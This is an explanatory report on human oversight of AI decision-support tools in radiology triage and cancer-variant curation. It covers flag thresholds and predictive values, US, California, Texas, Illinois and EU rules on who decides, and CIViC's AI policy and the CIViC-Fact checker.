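# Who makes the final decision when AI flags a clinical or genomic case

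## Flags, recommendations and decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or advice about a particular patient's care. Older versions follow rules written by people, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Many newer ones use machine learning, where developers train a model on past examples and then use it to score new cases. Hospitals use such models to move urgent brain scans up a radiologist's reading list, and genetics laboratories use them to rank the DNA differences in a patient's genome. Insurers use them to select claims for coverage review, which assesses whether care is medically necessary and whether the insurer will pay. Editors of genomic databases use them to sift new publications.

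Organisations that adopt these tools commonly give an assurance that a qualified person makes the final decision. The *AI Editorial Policies* of CIViC, an open database of cancer variants, require that a human editor always make the final decision. The strength of such an assurance depends on what the software has already decided by the time the person looks, and on which cases never reach that person.

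### From a score to a decision

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. A few minutes later, the scan appears on the radiologist's list marked "possible bleed".

The label is based on a score. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) cleared for sale one tool of this kind, called Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma. Its makers trained a neural network on more than 200,000 brain scans that radiologists had labelled, and the network gives each new scan a score for each type of bleed. Staff in a busy department can't act on a score of 0.08 without knowing whether that is high.

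The threshold is the score above which the system raises a flag, and somebody has to choose it. In the Annalise tests on thin-slice scans, a threshold of about 0.06 caught 91.4% of bleeds between the brain and the skull and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the scans without one. Raising the threshold to about 0.14 on the same network cut the wrong flags to 3.1%, but the tool then caught only 86.5% of the bleeds. The choice between these settings can't be settled by engineering alone, because it depends on how bad a missed bleed is compared with an unnecessary review. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement for every patient scanned. The same threshold can also perform differently on other types of scan. At about 0.06, the tool caught 82.4% of the bleeds on thicker slices.

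When a score exceeds the threshold, the software flags the case for attention but does not decide what anyone does about it. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines triage software for medical images as software that prioritises time-sensitive scans for review and provides nothing else from its analysis. A radiologist learns from the Annalise flag that a scan may show a bleed, but not where in the image to look. The benefit is that somebody looks at the scan sooner. The notification took about 82 seconds in the maker's own bench test.

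Some systems go further and issue a recommendation, which proposes a particular action or classification, such as calling the neurosurgeon or recalling the patient for a biopsy. The clinician can then accept or reject the proposal, whereas a flag leaves them to form their own view from the images.

A clinician then reads the scan. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at the Geneva University Hospitals. A resident, a doctor still training in radiology, drafts the report on each emergency head scan, and a board-certified attending radiologist checks it and approves the final version. For three months, the researchers ran a commercial bleed detector on these scans without showing its output to either doctor. The software wrongly flagged 101 scans. In 35 of them, it had mistaken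 thickening of the membranes that divide the brain for bleeding, and in others it had flagged dense masses, image artefacts, calcium deposits or ordinary blood vessels. The radiologist can tell a calcified artery from fresh blood, and the doctors can also use what they know of the patient's history.

Reading the scan and treating the patient are also separate decisions, and different people often make them. The attending radiologist decides what goes in the report, while an emergency physician or a surgeon decides whether the patient has surgery.

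### What makes something a decision

A final decision has three features. It settles what happens to the patient, claim, report or record. It is made by a qualified reviewer, whose licence, certification or appointed role gives them the authority to make it. Others, such as a patient, colleague or court, can ask the reviewer for reasons.

The "possible bleed" label has none of these marks by itself. Somebody must still read the scan whether the label is right or wrong, so the patient's diagnosis and treatment remain open. The software holds no licence, and its notification gives no reasons that anyone could question, whereas a radiologist can point to a bright crescent under the skull and explain why she took it for blood. The flag does settle the order of reading, however. The Annalise tool never lowers a scan's priority, but every scan it moves up the queue makes others wait longer.

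An organisation can nonetheless let a flag determine the outcome of a case. If a department sends every flagged patient straight to the surgical team and the radiologist signs whatever the label suggests, the threshold for raising a flag determines the outcome, even though a radiologist has signed.

A well-developed legal treatment of this situation comes from a consumer credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its clients made the decisions. However, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself a "decision" under Article 22 of the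 EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The judges reasoned that companies could get round the rule if the score counted only as preparation. They added that the agency would then have no duty under that rule to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information.

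The ruling rests on one court's findings about how banks behave, and it does not make any hospital's flag a decision in law. Hospitals can still use its test, because the judges looked at how the recipient acts on the number and gave little weight to how the sender described it. A hospital can begin by counting how often its reviewers depart from the flag. If they rarely do, the flags may be good, or the reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or without looking for such evidence.

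### Four arrangements, and the cases without a flag

Flagging is designed to draw attention to a scan. Bleeds the software misses are in the unflagged scans, and whether anyone finds them depends on how the organisation has divided the work.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who sees the unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case | Reads all cases, the flagged ones sooner | The same reviewers, later in the queue |
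| A person decides only flagged cases | Confirms or rejects each flag | Nobody, unless someone checks a sample |
| The system acts and a person can intervene | Watches the system's actions and can stop them | Nobody as a matter of course, since alerts concern actions |
| The system acts alone | Nothing on the individual case | Nobody, unless someone audits the results later |

A human is in the loop in the strict sense only when a person decides every case before anything takes effect in that case. Triage tools for head scans meet this definition under the terms of their clearance. When the FDA (2026) cleared Annalise software for a type of stroke, the conditions of use included a warning that the absence of an alert does not exclude a stroke, so someone must also read the scans the software doesn't flag.

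When a person decides only the flagged cases, the process can look just as safe to the reviewer, because a person has approved every positive result. But no one reviews the other cases, so leaving a case unflagged is the final decision. The curators of COSMIC, a database of mutations in cancer, use models to pre-screen search results and pick out papers likely to contain usable data, hundreds of publications a week, according to a webinar description from QIAGEN, a genomics company. If curators read only what the models select, a relevant paper that scores too low is excluded without anyone having rejected it.

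The other two arrangements involve autonomous systems, whose output takes effect without a person deciding on that case. In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) uses the word more broadly in *CPT Appendix S*, the classification it applies when wording billing codes for AI services. Its editorial panel accepted the latest revisions in May 2026. The AMA calls software autonomous when it produces a clinical interpretation without a physician's concurrent involvement, and distinguishes three levels. At Level I, the software issues a recommendation that a physician must implement or reject. At Level II, it must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the action starts automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. A department can therefore use an "autonomous" Level I product and still have a person decide every case.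 Even Level III requires physicians to review performance, typically over many interventions, so no level covers a system without oversight.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Two ratios describe how well a system's flags match true problems. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the system flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that mark a true problem.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 20 contain a true problem. The system flags 90 cases, and 16 of those flags are correct. Its sensitivity is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its positive predictive value is 16 out of 90, or about 18%. It misses four problems among the 910 unflagged cases and wrongly flags 74 cases. Someone who knows only the 80% figure might expect most flags to be correct, but more than four in five are wrong.

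Rarity is the cause. A third ratio, specificity, is the share of problem-free cases that the system leaves unflagged, here 906 out of 980, or about 92%. That is respectable, but the remaining 8% of a large group easily outnumbers 80% of a tiny one. With prevalence as the share of all cases that contain the problem, the relation is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

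If 200 of the 1,000 cases contain the problem, the same system raises 160 right flags and about 60 wrong ones, and its positive predictive value increases to 73%. If only 2 cases contain it, the value falls to about 2%. Even a system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises about ten wrong flags for every right one when the condition affects one person in 1,000.

The Geneva data show the same effect. Of the 2,153 scans, 15.4% showed a bleed, and the software had a sensitivity of 84% and a positive predictive value of 73.2%. Results by the reason for the scan can be calculated from the counts that Pedrini and colleagues give. When the doctor suspected a bleed, 20.1% of scans showed one and about 79% of the flags were right. Among scans for a suspected stroke from a blocked artery, 8.9% showed a bleed and only about 63% of the flags were right, even though the software was more sensitive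 in that group and its specificity was almost the same.

A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, reports an even lower positive predictive value for unselected emergency patients, between 49.6% and 60.8%, and concludes that treatment cannot be based on the software's output alone. The positive predictive value can look much higher in a device's own test set. About two thirds of the thin-slice scans in the Annalise tests contained a bleed, so a value calculated from that set would overstate how often the tool's flags are correct in an ordinary emergency department.

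The meta-analysis is less convincing on unflagged scans. Fewer than 2% of them contain a bleed in typical emergency departments, and the meta-analysis takes this as support for confidently moving them down the queue, which the Annalise tools never do. But this percentage also depends on how rare bleeds are. In the invented example, 99.6% of unflagged cases are free of the problem, but the figure would have been 98% even if the system had flagged nothing. In Geneva, 97% of unflagged scans were clear, and the other 53 showed blood inside the skull, often a small or thin bleed. Residents working without the software missed 12 bleeds, six of which the software had flagged. That comparison probably favors the residents slightly, because it used the attending radiologist's report as the reference, and that report began as the resident's draft. The six bleeds the software caught are still a fair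 argument for having the flag, though it also missed 53, which is a strong argument for reading every scan.

### The genomic vocabulary

A genetic variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Everyone carries millions of variants, and nearly all are harmless. Most of the candidates that a program picks out as the cause of a rare disease will therefore be wrong.

Variant classification is the judgement of whether a DNA change causes disease. Laboratories commonly use five grades: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. A variant is of uncertain significance when the evidence does not support calling it either harmful or harmless. Any grade a program proposes is a recommendation until a qualified reviewer adopts it.

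A knowledgebase, in this report, is a curated database of published findings about what genetic variants mean for patients. Curators read the papers and record the evidence in a standard form, as CIViC's curators do for cancer variants. A mistaken entry can affect more patients than a mistake in one patient's report, because other laboratories may consult the entry when they classify the same variant in someone else.

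## Whom the law and professional rules name as the decider in patient care

When hospital software that reads patients' electronic records warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, someone must decide whether to start antibiotics. Several kinds of law affect who that must be. Device law sets conditions on the software and its maker, while licensing law reserves diagnosis and treatment for people with the right licence. Newer AI laws add duties for the hospital. Some require a clinician to make the decision, while others require only that a clinician be able to make it.

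### Decision support that US law does not treat as a device

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must follow FDA rules, which for many products include a review before sale. In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains its reading of that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for makers. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

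1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
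4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The head-scan tools described earlier are devices because they analyse images. Much genomic software is a device for a similar reason, because the FDA treats a genetic sequence as a pattern. The FDA also counts the standard file that lists where a patient's DNA differs from the reference, so a program that reads this file and recommends approved drugs is a device. The FDA says software can be exempt if, for example, a clinician types in the result of an FDA-authorised test for mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer, and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test. The software must also meet the criterion on independent review.

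That criterion comes closest to a rule about who decides. A professional who can check the reasoning behind a recommendation can catch a bad one, so the FDA has less need to check the product first. The agency recommends that makers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. For each patient, the output should also show relevant details and any missing or unexpected data. Makers can use another approach if it lets the professional review the reasoning equally well.

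Two of the FDA's examples show how the criterion applies. Software that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure meets the criterion because it identifies the guideline behind the list, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The second example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the user has enough time and training to assess the evidence, but it fails because the professional cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the maker tested it on separate data, or which variables drove the suggestion.

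A product that fails the criterion is a device, and the FDA can allow its sale even if no clinician can follow its reasoning. Regulatory review of the product then takes the place of the clinician's ability to check that reasoning.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions criterion by criterion. The 2022 text included a sentence classifying software as a device if it gave one specific answer when it could have offered a list of options. The new text omits that sentence, but a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, on recommendations. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion.

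The FDA calls this enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency could have widened its reading of the criterion but instead chose a policy it can withdraw. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), adds that the FDA leaves developers to evaluate when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate, so the policy's scope remains open.

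Under the new policy, a company can offer, without device review, a tool that recommends a single antibiotic if the company judges that the patient's symptoms and history leave one appropriate choice. The doctor can simply agree with that recommendation, whereas a list of five antibiotics would require the doctor to choose one. The FDA's examples describe the output as something for a professional to consider, and several add that the professional should review, revise and finalise it. These descriptions cover how the maker intends people to use the product, but they don't give the doctor any more time to review the output.

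The FDA has also loosened its approach to risk scores. Its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device output. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will not oversee software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that this does not extend to every product that produces a risk score. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

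The 24-hour limit reflects the agency's approach to urgency. In 2022 it discussed automation bias under the criterion on recommendations, and in January 2026 it moved that discussion to the criterion on independent review. The agency reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is more likely to over-rely on a recommendation and unlikely to have time to review its basis. Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot be exempt, even if it explains the basis for its recommendations well.

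The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January, replacing the 6 January version. The revision history describes a minor correction on two pages that deletes a reference to time-critical decisions, to match the earlier update. Gonzalez and Newberger, writing before the reissue, noticed that one such reference remained under the criterion on recommendations. The correction does not change the policy on single recommendations or urgent use. The hospital's sepsis alert is a device under either version because the FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional among the products it continues to regulate.

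All four criteria concern the product and what its maker intends. They place no duty on the clinician, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation unread has not breached them. *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), a summary by an industry group, the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, likewise states that the FDA's guidance covers software functions and does not regulate clinical practice. The guidance doesn't bind makers either, except where it repeats the statute. The FDA defines a health professional broadly enough to include nurses, dentists and clinical social workers. State licensing law determines whether the nurse or the doctor may act on the sepsis alert.

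### California's AB 1979

California already allows only a natural person with a licence to practise medicine, and an AI system may not diagnose or treat a patient, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for its August meeting. Physicians may use AI, but they must still meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that other reasonably prudent physicians would use in similar circumstances.

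AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds duties for health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and the offices of group practices. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *AB 1979* (2026), contains two main rules.

The first duty concerns software that informs care. The organisation must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider, acting within their scope of practice, "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". It applies whenever an AI system's prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids a clinical decision about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Because the definition includes timing, it appears to cover a flag that only moves a scan up a reading list.

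The other rule prohibits the organisation from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. This prohibition has no "reasonable steps" qualifier. For example, a hospital could not have the sepsis software prescribe antibiotics by itself or guide an unlicensed assistant through a task that requires a nursing licence. AB 1979 does not list the reserved functions, so the hospital must look them up in the licensing law for each profession.

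The exemptions cover work that needs no professional judgement. An organisation can still automate reminders, notices that a record has changed, and help for patients looking for information. Scheduling, processing payments and providing educational material also fall outside the definition of clinical decision support, to the extent that doing them independently requires no licence. Trainees may use AI in supervised programmes while they work towards a licence.

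The Medical Board and the Osteopathic Medical Board have jurisdiction over violations by physicians. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the relevant licensing board can seek a court order to stop it.

Some summaries of the act describe a stronger duty than it imposes. In *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), under a heading that says the clinician makes the final call, the law firm Holland & Knight describes a duty to ensure that a provider exercises independent judgement. The act requires reasonable steps to preserve the provider's ability to exercise that judgement. A hospital could meet this duty even if a particular doctor never disagreed with the software. It would have more trouble doing so if doctors had 20 seconds per alert, could not open the underlying record, or needed a manager's permission to dismiss a recommendation.

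### The clause California removed

An earlier version of AB 1979 came closer to requiring a human decision. According to the Medical Board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for its May meeting, the bill at first barred AI from replacing a licensed professional's judgement. After significant opposition, the April text instead required organisations to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on the output of decision support software, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. Clinical decisions included assessing patients, educating them about their care, and handing responsibility for a patient to a colleague.

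The California Hospital Association objected that the clause made hospitals legally responsible for something only the individual clinician could control. It also argued that state rules on sharing records already oblige hospitals to use software that sorts and prioritises information. Under the clause, hospitals would have had to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on those tools.

By July, legislators had replaced the clause with the duty to take reasonable steps. The April text also treated violations as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, but the enacted law's new section on clinical AI contains no such penalty. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's final position as neutral.

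The hospitals reasonably pointed out that a signature doesn't show whether a doctor thought independently or agreed with the screen. But a hospital controls the conditions in which its doctors think, including how many alerts each one handles and what information they can see, and the enacted duty applies to these conditions. The change removed any direct requirement about the basis of the decision. California's duty on organisations concerns what clinicians are able to do, whereas the European judges in the SCHUFA credit case examined what banks actually did with the score. A regulator can check what clinicians are able to do more easily, but this reveals less about how a patient's case was settled.

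Newsom signed a companion law, SB 503, that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Holland & Knight report that it requires developers and users of clinical decision support to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could lead to worse access, care or outcomes for people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Developers must give the organisations that use their systems documentation on training data, performance and intended uses, and those organisations must monitor the effects. SB 503 does not specify who makes the final decision, but it may help whoever does. For example, a doctor who knows that a sepsis model performs poorly in a group of patients has a reason to doubt the lack of an alert for a patient in that group.

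Newsom vetoed SB 903, a psychotherapy bill that would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and other therapeutic decisions. He objected that its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools. He also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers from retaliation for deciding to follow or disregard AI software.

### Other states

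Texas places the duty to review on the individual practitioner. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients about the use of AI. California did not enact a duty to review. The review in Texas can be brief, however, and the law does not require practitioners to form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

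Illinois adopted much of what Newsom vetoed. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may generate a treatment plan only if the licensed professional reviews and approves it. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law specifies who must approve the AI's work, but it covers only mental health care, so it would not apply to the hospital's sepsis alert.

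Some laws with the firmest wording about human decisions do not cover treatment. According to *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, a blog post from the software vendor Paubox, Washington's SB 5395 reserves the final adverse decision for a licensed or qualified health professional, but the law applies to insurers and health plans that review requests for care. A hospital that finds "final decision" in a state's AI law should therefore check whether the decision concerns treatment or payment.

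### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital is normally a deployer. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Much diagnostic software needs this assessment, because EU device rules place software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions above the lowest risk class.

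Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. With the sepsis alert, the people assigned to oversight would need to understand what the system can and cannot detect, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its alerts correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a given situation, and stop it. The Act requires these abilities as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a riskier or more autonomous system calls for stronger oversight.

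Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters most here, because a junior doctor who understands the sepsis model but may not depart from its advice would not qualify. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them.

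Neither article names the treating doctor or requires anyone to approve each output in medicine. Article 14 does contain such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators could have required a decision on every case for medical devices too, but did not. For the sepsis alert, a hospital might appoint a specialist to oversee the system across all wards, while national professional law still determines who may prescribe for the patient.

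These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press notice presents as simplification for companies, postponed them. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. The 2 December 2027 date in many summaries applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes employment and education.

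The content of the duties could also change before 2028. The Omnibus limits certain requirements of the AI Act where EU device law gives equivalent or higher protection, and the European Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. Until it does, hospitals and device makers cannot know whether this will affect Article 14. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the provisional deal in May fully exempted machinery from direct application of the Act but gave medical devices only the narrower mechanism for overlapping rules.

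In December 2025, the Commission published a separate proposal to revise EU device law that would treat medical devices similarly to machinery. If Parliament and the Council adopted that part, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply directly to AI in medical devices, and the Commission would have to add AI requirements to the rules under device law. The proposal does not change any duties unless it is adopted. A hospital that is buying a system now and expects to use it after August 2028 can reasonably plan for both articles while following the revision's progress.

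Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For patients, the delay means another year in which the AI Act does not require hospitals to give anyone the authority to override a diagnostic device. EU data protection law still restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and national rules on medical practice still apply.

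### Medical boards and associations

Professional bodies in the United States put responsibility on the physician more plainly than most of these laws do. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted recommendations on AI in 2024, and the Medical Board of California still pointed to them in August 2026. The federation holds physicians responsible for how they use AI. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why.

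This test requires more than a signature. A doctor who orders antibiotics after a sepsis alert should be able to point to the patient's fever, blood pressure or laboratory results, and the alert alone would be a poor justification. The recommendations have no legal force unless a state board adopts them or applies the same reasoning in a disciplinary case.

Under the AMA's principles for AI, first published in 2023, decisions that AI influences should have specified points at which a human intervenes, and the physician's judgement should enter earlier in the plan of care as the potential harm to the patient grows. This gives some guidance on timing, which the statutes mostly don't specify. A doctor who first looks at an AI treatment plan after the nurse has given the first dose can still change the plan, but the most consequential decision may already have been made.

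Professional groups and regulators that agree clinicians are responsible still disagree about legislation. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which regulates therapists and social workers, supported it. The Medical Board stayed neutral. In May, its staff had called the aim of protecting human clinical judgement laudable but asked whether the bill struck the right balance. The California Medical Association was listed as opposing the April text unless it was amended, but was not on the Medical Board's list for the July text. The California Radiological Society was still on the list, asking for further amendments. Radiologists already use more AI software than most other specialists, and a broadly worded duty would have applied to much of their daily work reading scans.

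### Finding the decider

The rules overlap, so a single case can fall under several rows of this table. Starting in January 2027, the sepsis alert will fall under the first three rows in California.

| Setting | Named decider | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support software, exempt or regulated | None for the individual case; exemption requires that a health professional can review the basis for a recommendation | The maker's intended use of the product | FDA, against the maker |
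| Medical practice in California | A licensed physician | Diagnosing or treating a patient | Medical Board of California or Osteopathic Medical Board |
| California facilities, clinics and practices, from 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider, who must keep the ability to judge independently | AI output that informs care, or AI that would perform a licensed function alone | The licensing board for the profession |
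| Texas practitioners using AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner, who must review the AI-created records | Use of AI for these purposes | State attorney general and licensing agencies |
| Psychotherapy in Illinois | The licensed professional, who must approve treatment plans | AI that generates a recommendation or plan | Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
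| EU hospitals using high-risk AI medical devices, from 2 August 2028 | Overseers whom the hospital appoints; national law determines who treats the patient | Use of the high-risk system | National market surveillance authorities |

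## Using AI as a first filter in a cancer variant database

Patient care laws don't specify who may accept an entry in a genomic database, so database operators largely set their own rules. CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) publishes its rules in detail. Researchers have also run an AI checker over its entries and asked experts to review the results, so there is data on what people decided about the AI's flags.

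### Who submits and who accepts

CIViC doesn't require curators to have any particular training or background. According to its *Users* help page, a newcomer who signs in with a Google, ORCID or GitHub account becomes a curator straight away.

Curators mostly submit evidence items, which are structured records of what one publication found about a variant. The source must be a paper indexed in PubMed or an abstract from one of two cancer societies. *Standard operating procedure for curation and clinical interpretation of variants in cancer* (Danos, Krysiak and colleagues, 2019) lists 12 required fields, including the gene, the variant, the disease, the strength of the evidence, and whether the evidence supports the stated effect. An item about treatment must also name the drug. For example, one item draws on a trial of 808 patients with HER2-positive metastatic breast cancer and records that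 they responded to a combination of three drugs.

A new item appears on the public site immediately, with a yellow label. CIViC's *Curating Evidence* warns that such items may be incomplete or contain mistakes. Other users can comment on an item, suggest a revision, or flag it for an editor. An editor then accepts the item, which turns its label green, or rejects it. Users can still propose revisions to accepted items.

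CIViC's *Becoming an Editor* requires editors to have a publication record in a relevant field and to have reached at least an advanced stage of graduate study. They also need a record of work in the database, including at least ten submitted evidence items, five of them accepted. At least two existing editors and an administrator review each application.

Curators may reject their own submissions, so they can withdraw an item if they notice a mistake. They may not accept their own submissions, because acceptance tells readers that an expert other than the author has checked the item. *CIViCdb 2022* (Krysiak, Danos et al., 2022) reports that editors can't approve their own suggestions either, so at least two people have reviewed everything CIViC accepts. Editors also declare their conflicts of interest every year, and CIViC disables the editing powers of anyone whose declaration is out of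 date.

Editors' time is the main limit on how fast CIViC can grow. In December 2016, editors had accepted 1,678 of its 1,703 evidence items. By August 2022, the database had 328 contributors but only 32 editors, who had accepted 4,022 of 9,127 items, or 44%.

### The AI policy

CIViC's leaders issued version 1.0 of their AI policy in December 2025. It allows editors and administrators to use AI as an initial filter, either to check an entry's structured fields or to detect AI-written text. People review whatever the software flags, and a human editor decides whether to approve or reject it. The policy also requires a human expert to vet and approve everything added to the database, including entries the software didn't flag.

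CIViC gives several reasons for keeping people in charge. Its interpretations could influence research decisions, and AI-generated text can sound authoritative while slightly changing a source's meaning or degree of confidence. Language models also invent references. Unsupervised bulk additions can overwhelm the editors who review them. The project's leaders also want to protect its collaborative and educational character.

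Contributors may use AI to polish their own wording, search for papers, or draft a summary of a paper they have already read, as long as they check every point against the original. They may not:

- submit text that an AI wrote entirely or mainly
- ask an AI to decide what a variant means for patients, beyond what the source shows
- conceal substantial help from AI
- add references or data from an AI without verifying them
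- create or edit entries in bulk with AI, unless CIViC's team has approved this in a controlled setting
- enter confidential or unpublished information into an AI tool

One of the policy's examples shows why an editor has to read the cited paper and not just check that it exists. A contributor asks ChatGPT what a particular mutation does in cancer and gets a plausible answer with invented citations. The contributor then finds a real paper that mentions the mutation, attaches its PubMed number to ChatGPT's text, and submits the entry.

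*OncoCITE*, a preprint about a system of AI agents that reconstructs cancer databases from the literature, indirectly criticizes the ban on bulk creation by attributing delays, gaps and errors to manual curation. Anyone who wanted to load such a system's output into CIViC would first need the team's approval. The leaders don't object to AI drafting as such, and they disclose that an AI wrote the first draft of the policy, which they then heavily corrected and extended.

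### Contesting a flag

A curator who suspects that an entry contains unverified AI output can flag it for review. The contributor then has to show that the content is based on real sources and meets CIViC's standards. Editors may ask the contributor which sources they used and whether they used AI.

A contributor who thinks the flag is mistaken can appeal in the entry's comment thread, for example by explaining that they verified a statement but write in a style that resembles AI text. According to CIViC's *Comments*, CIViC encourages curators and editors to record their reasoning in these threads so others can read it. When editors reject an entry for breaking the policy, the contributor receives an explanation and can resubmit after proper curation. Repeated or serious violations can lead to suspension.

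Asking contributors for proof is reasonable, because they should have the paper in front of them. But the policy also lets non-native English speakers correct their grammar with ChatGPT without disclosing it, and AI-text detectors could well flag the result. The policy doesn't set a deadline for appeals or assign them to a different editor, so the person who rejected an entry may also judge the appeal.

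### How CIViC-Fact checks an entry

Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of CIViC's developers, tested a filter of this kind before CIViC issued the policy. Their preprint, *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, describes CIViC-Fact, a set of test cases and a checking program. The program checks whether an entry matches the paper it cites, but not whether the paper itself is right.

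The check has four steps:

1. The software turns the entry's structured fields into a claim, such as that a certain variant makes a certain cancer respond to a certain drug.
2. It divides the paper into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters. A model ranks them by relevance to the claim, and the software keeps the top five.
3. A language model reads the claim and the passages, and answers that they support the claim, refute it, or don't contain enough information.
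4. The software asks for this answer three times, because a language model's answers can vary. It flags the entry if any of the three differs from the answer the entry implies.

Some entries record that a study did not find an effect, so the expected answer for them is "refutes". A flag therefore means that the model's answer about the paper conflicts with the entry. Requiring two unexpected answers before flagging an entry would have produced fewer flags and possibly missed more errors.

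### Accuracy on the test cases

The best model was a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model, that the researchers had trained further on CIViC-Fact. It chose the right answer in 89% of test cases with passages selected by curators, and in up to 85% with passages retrieved by the software. Without extra training, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 reached 74% and 72% with the curators' passages. Both are 2025 models, so these scores are weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

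An editor can't tell from the 89% how often a flag on a real entry will be right. The researchers divided the test cases almost equally among the three answers and created many of the faulty cases themselves, for instance by replacing a disease with a broader or narrower term. Most real entries are sound, so wrong flags can outnumber right ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases.

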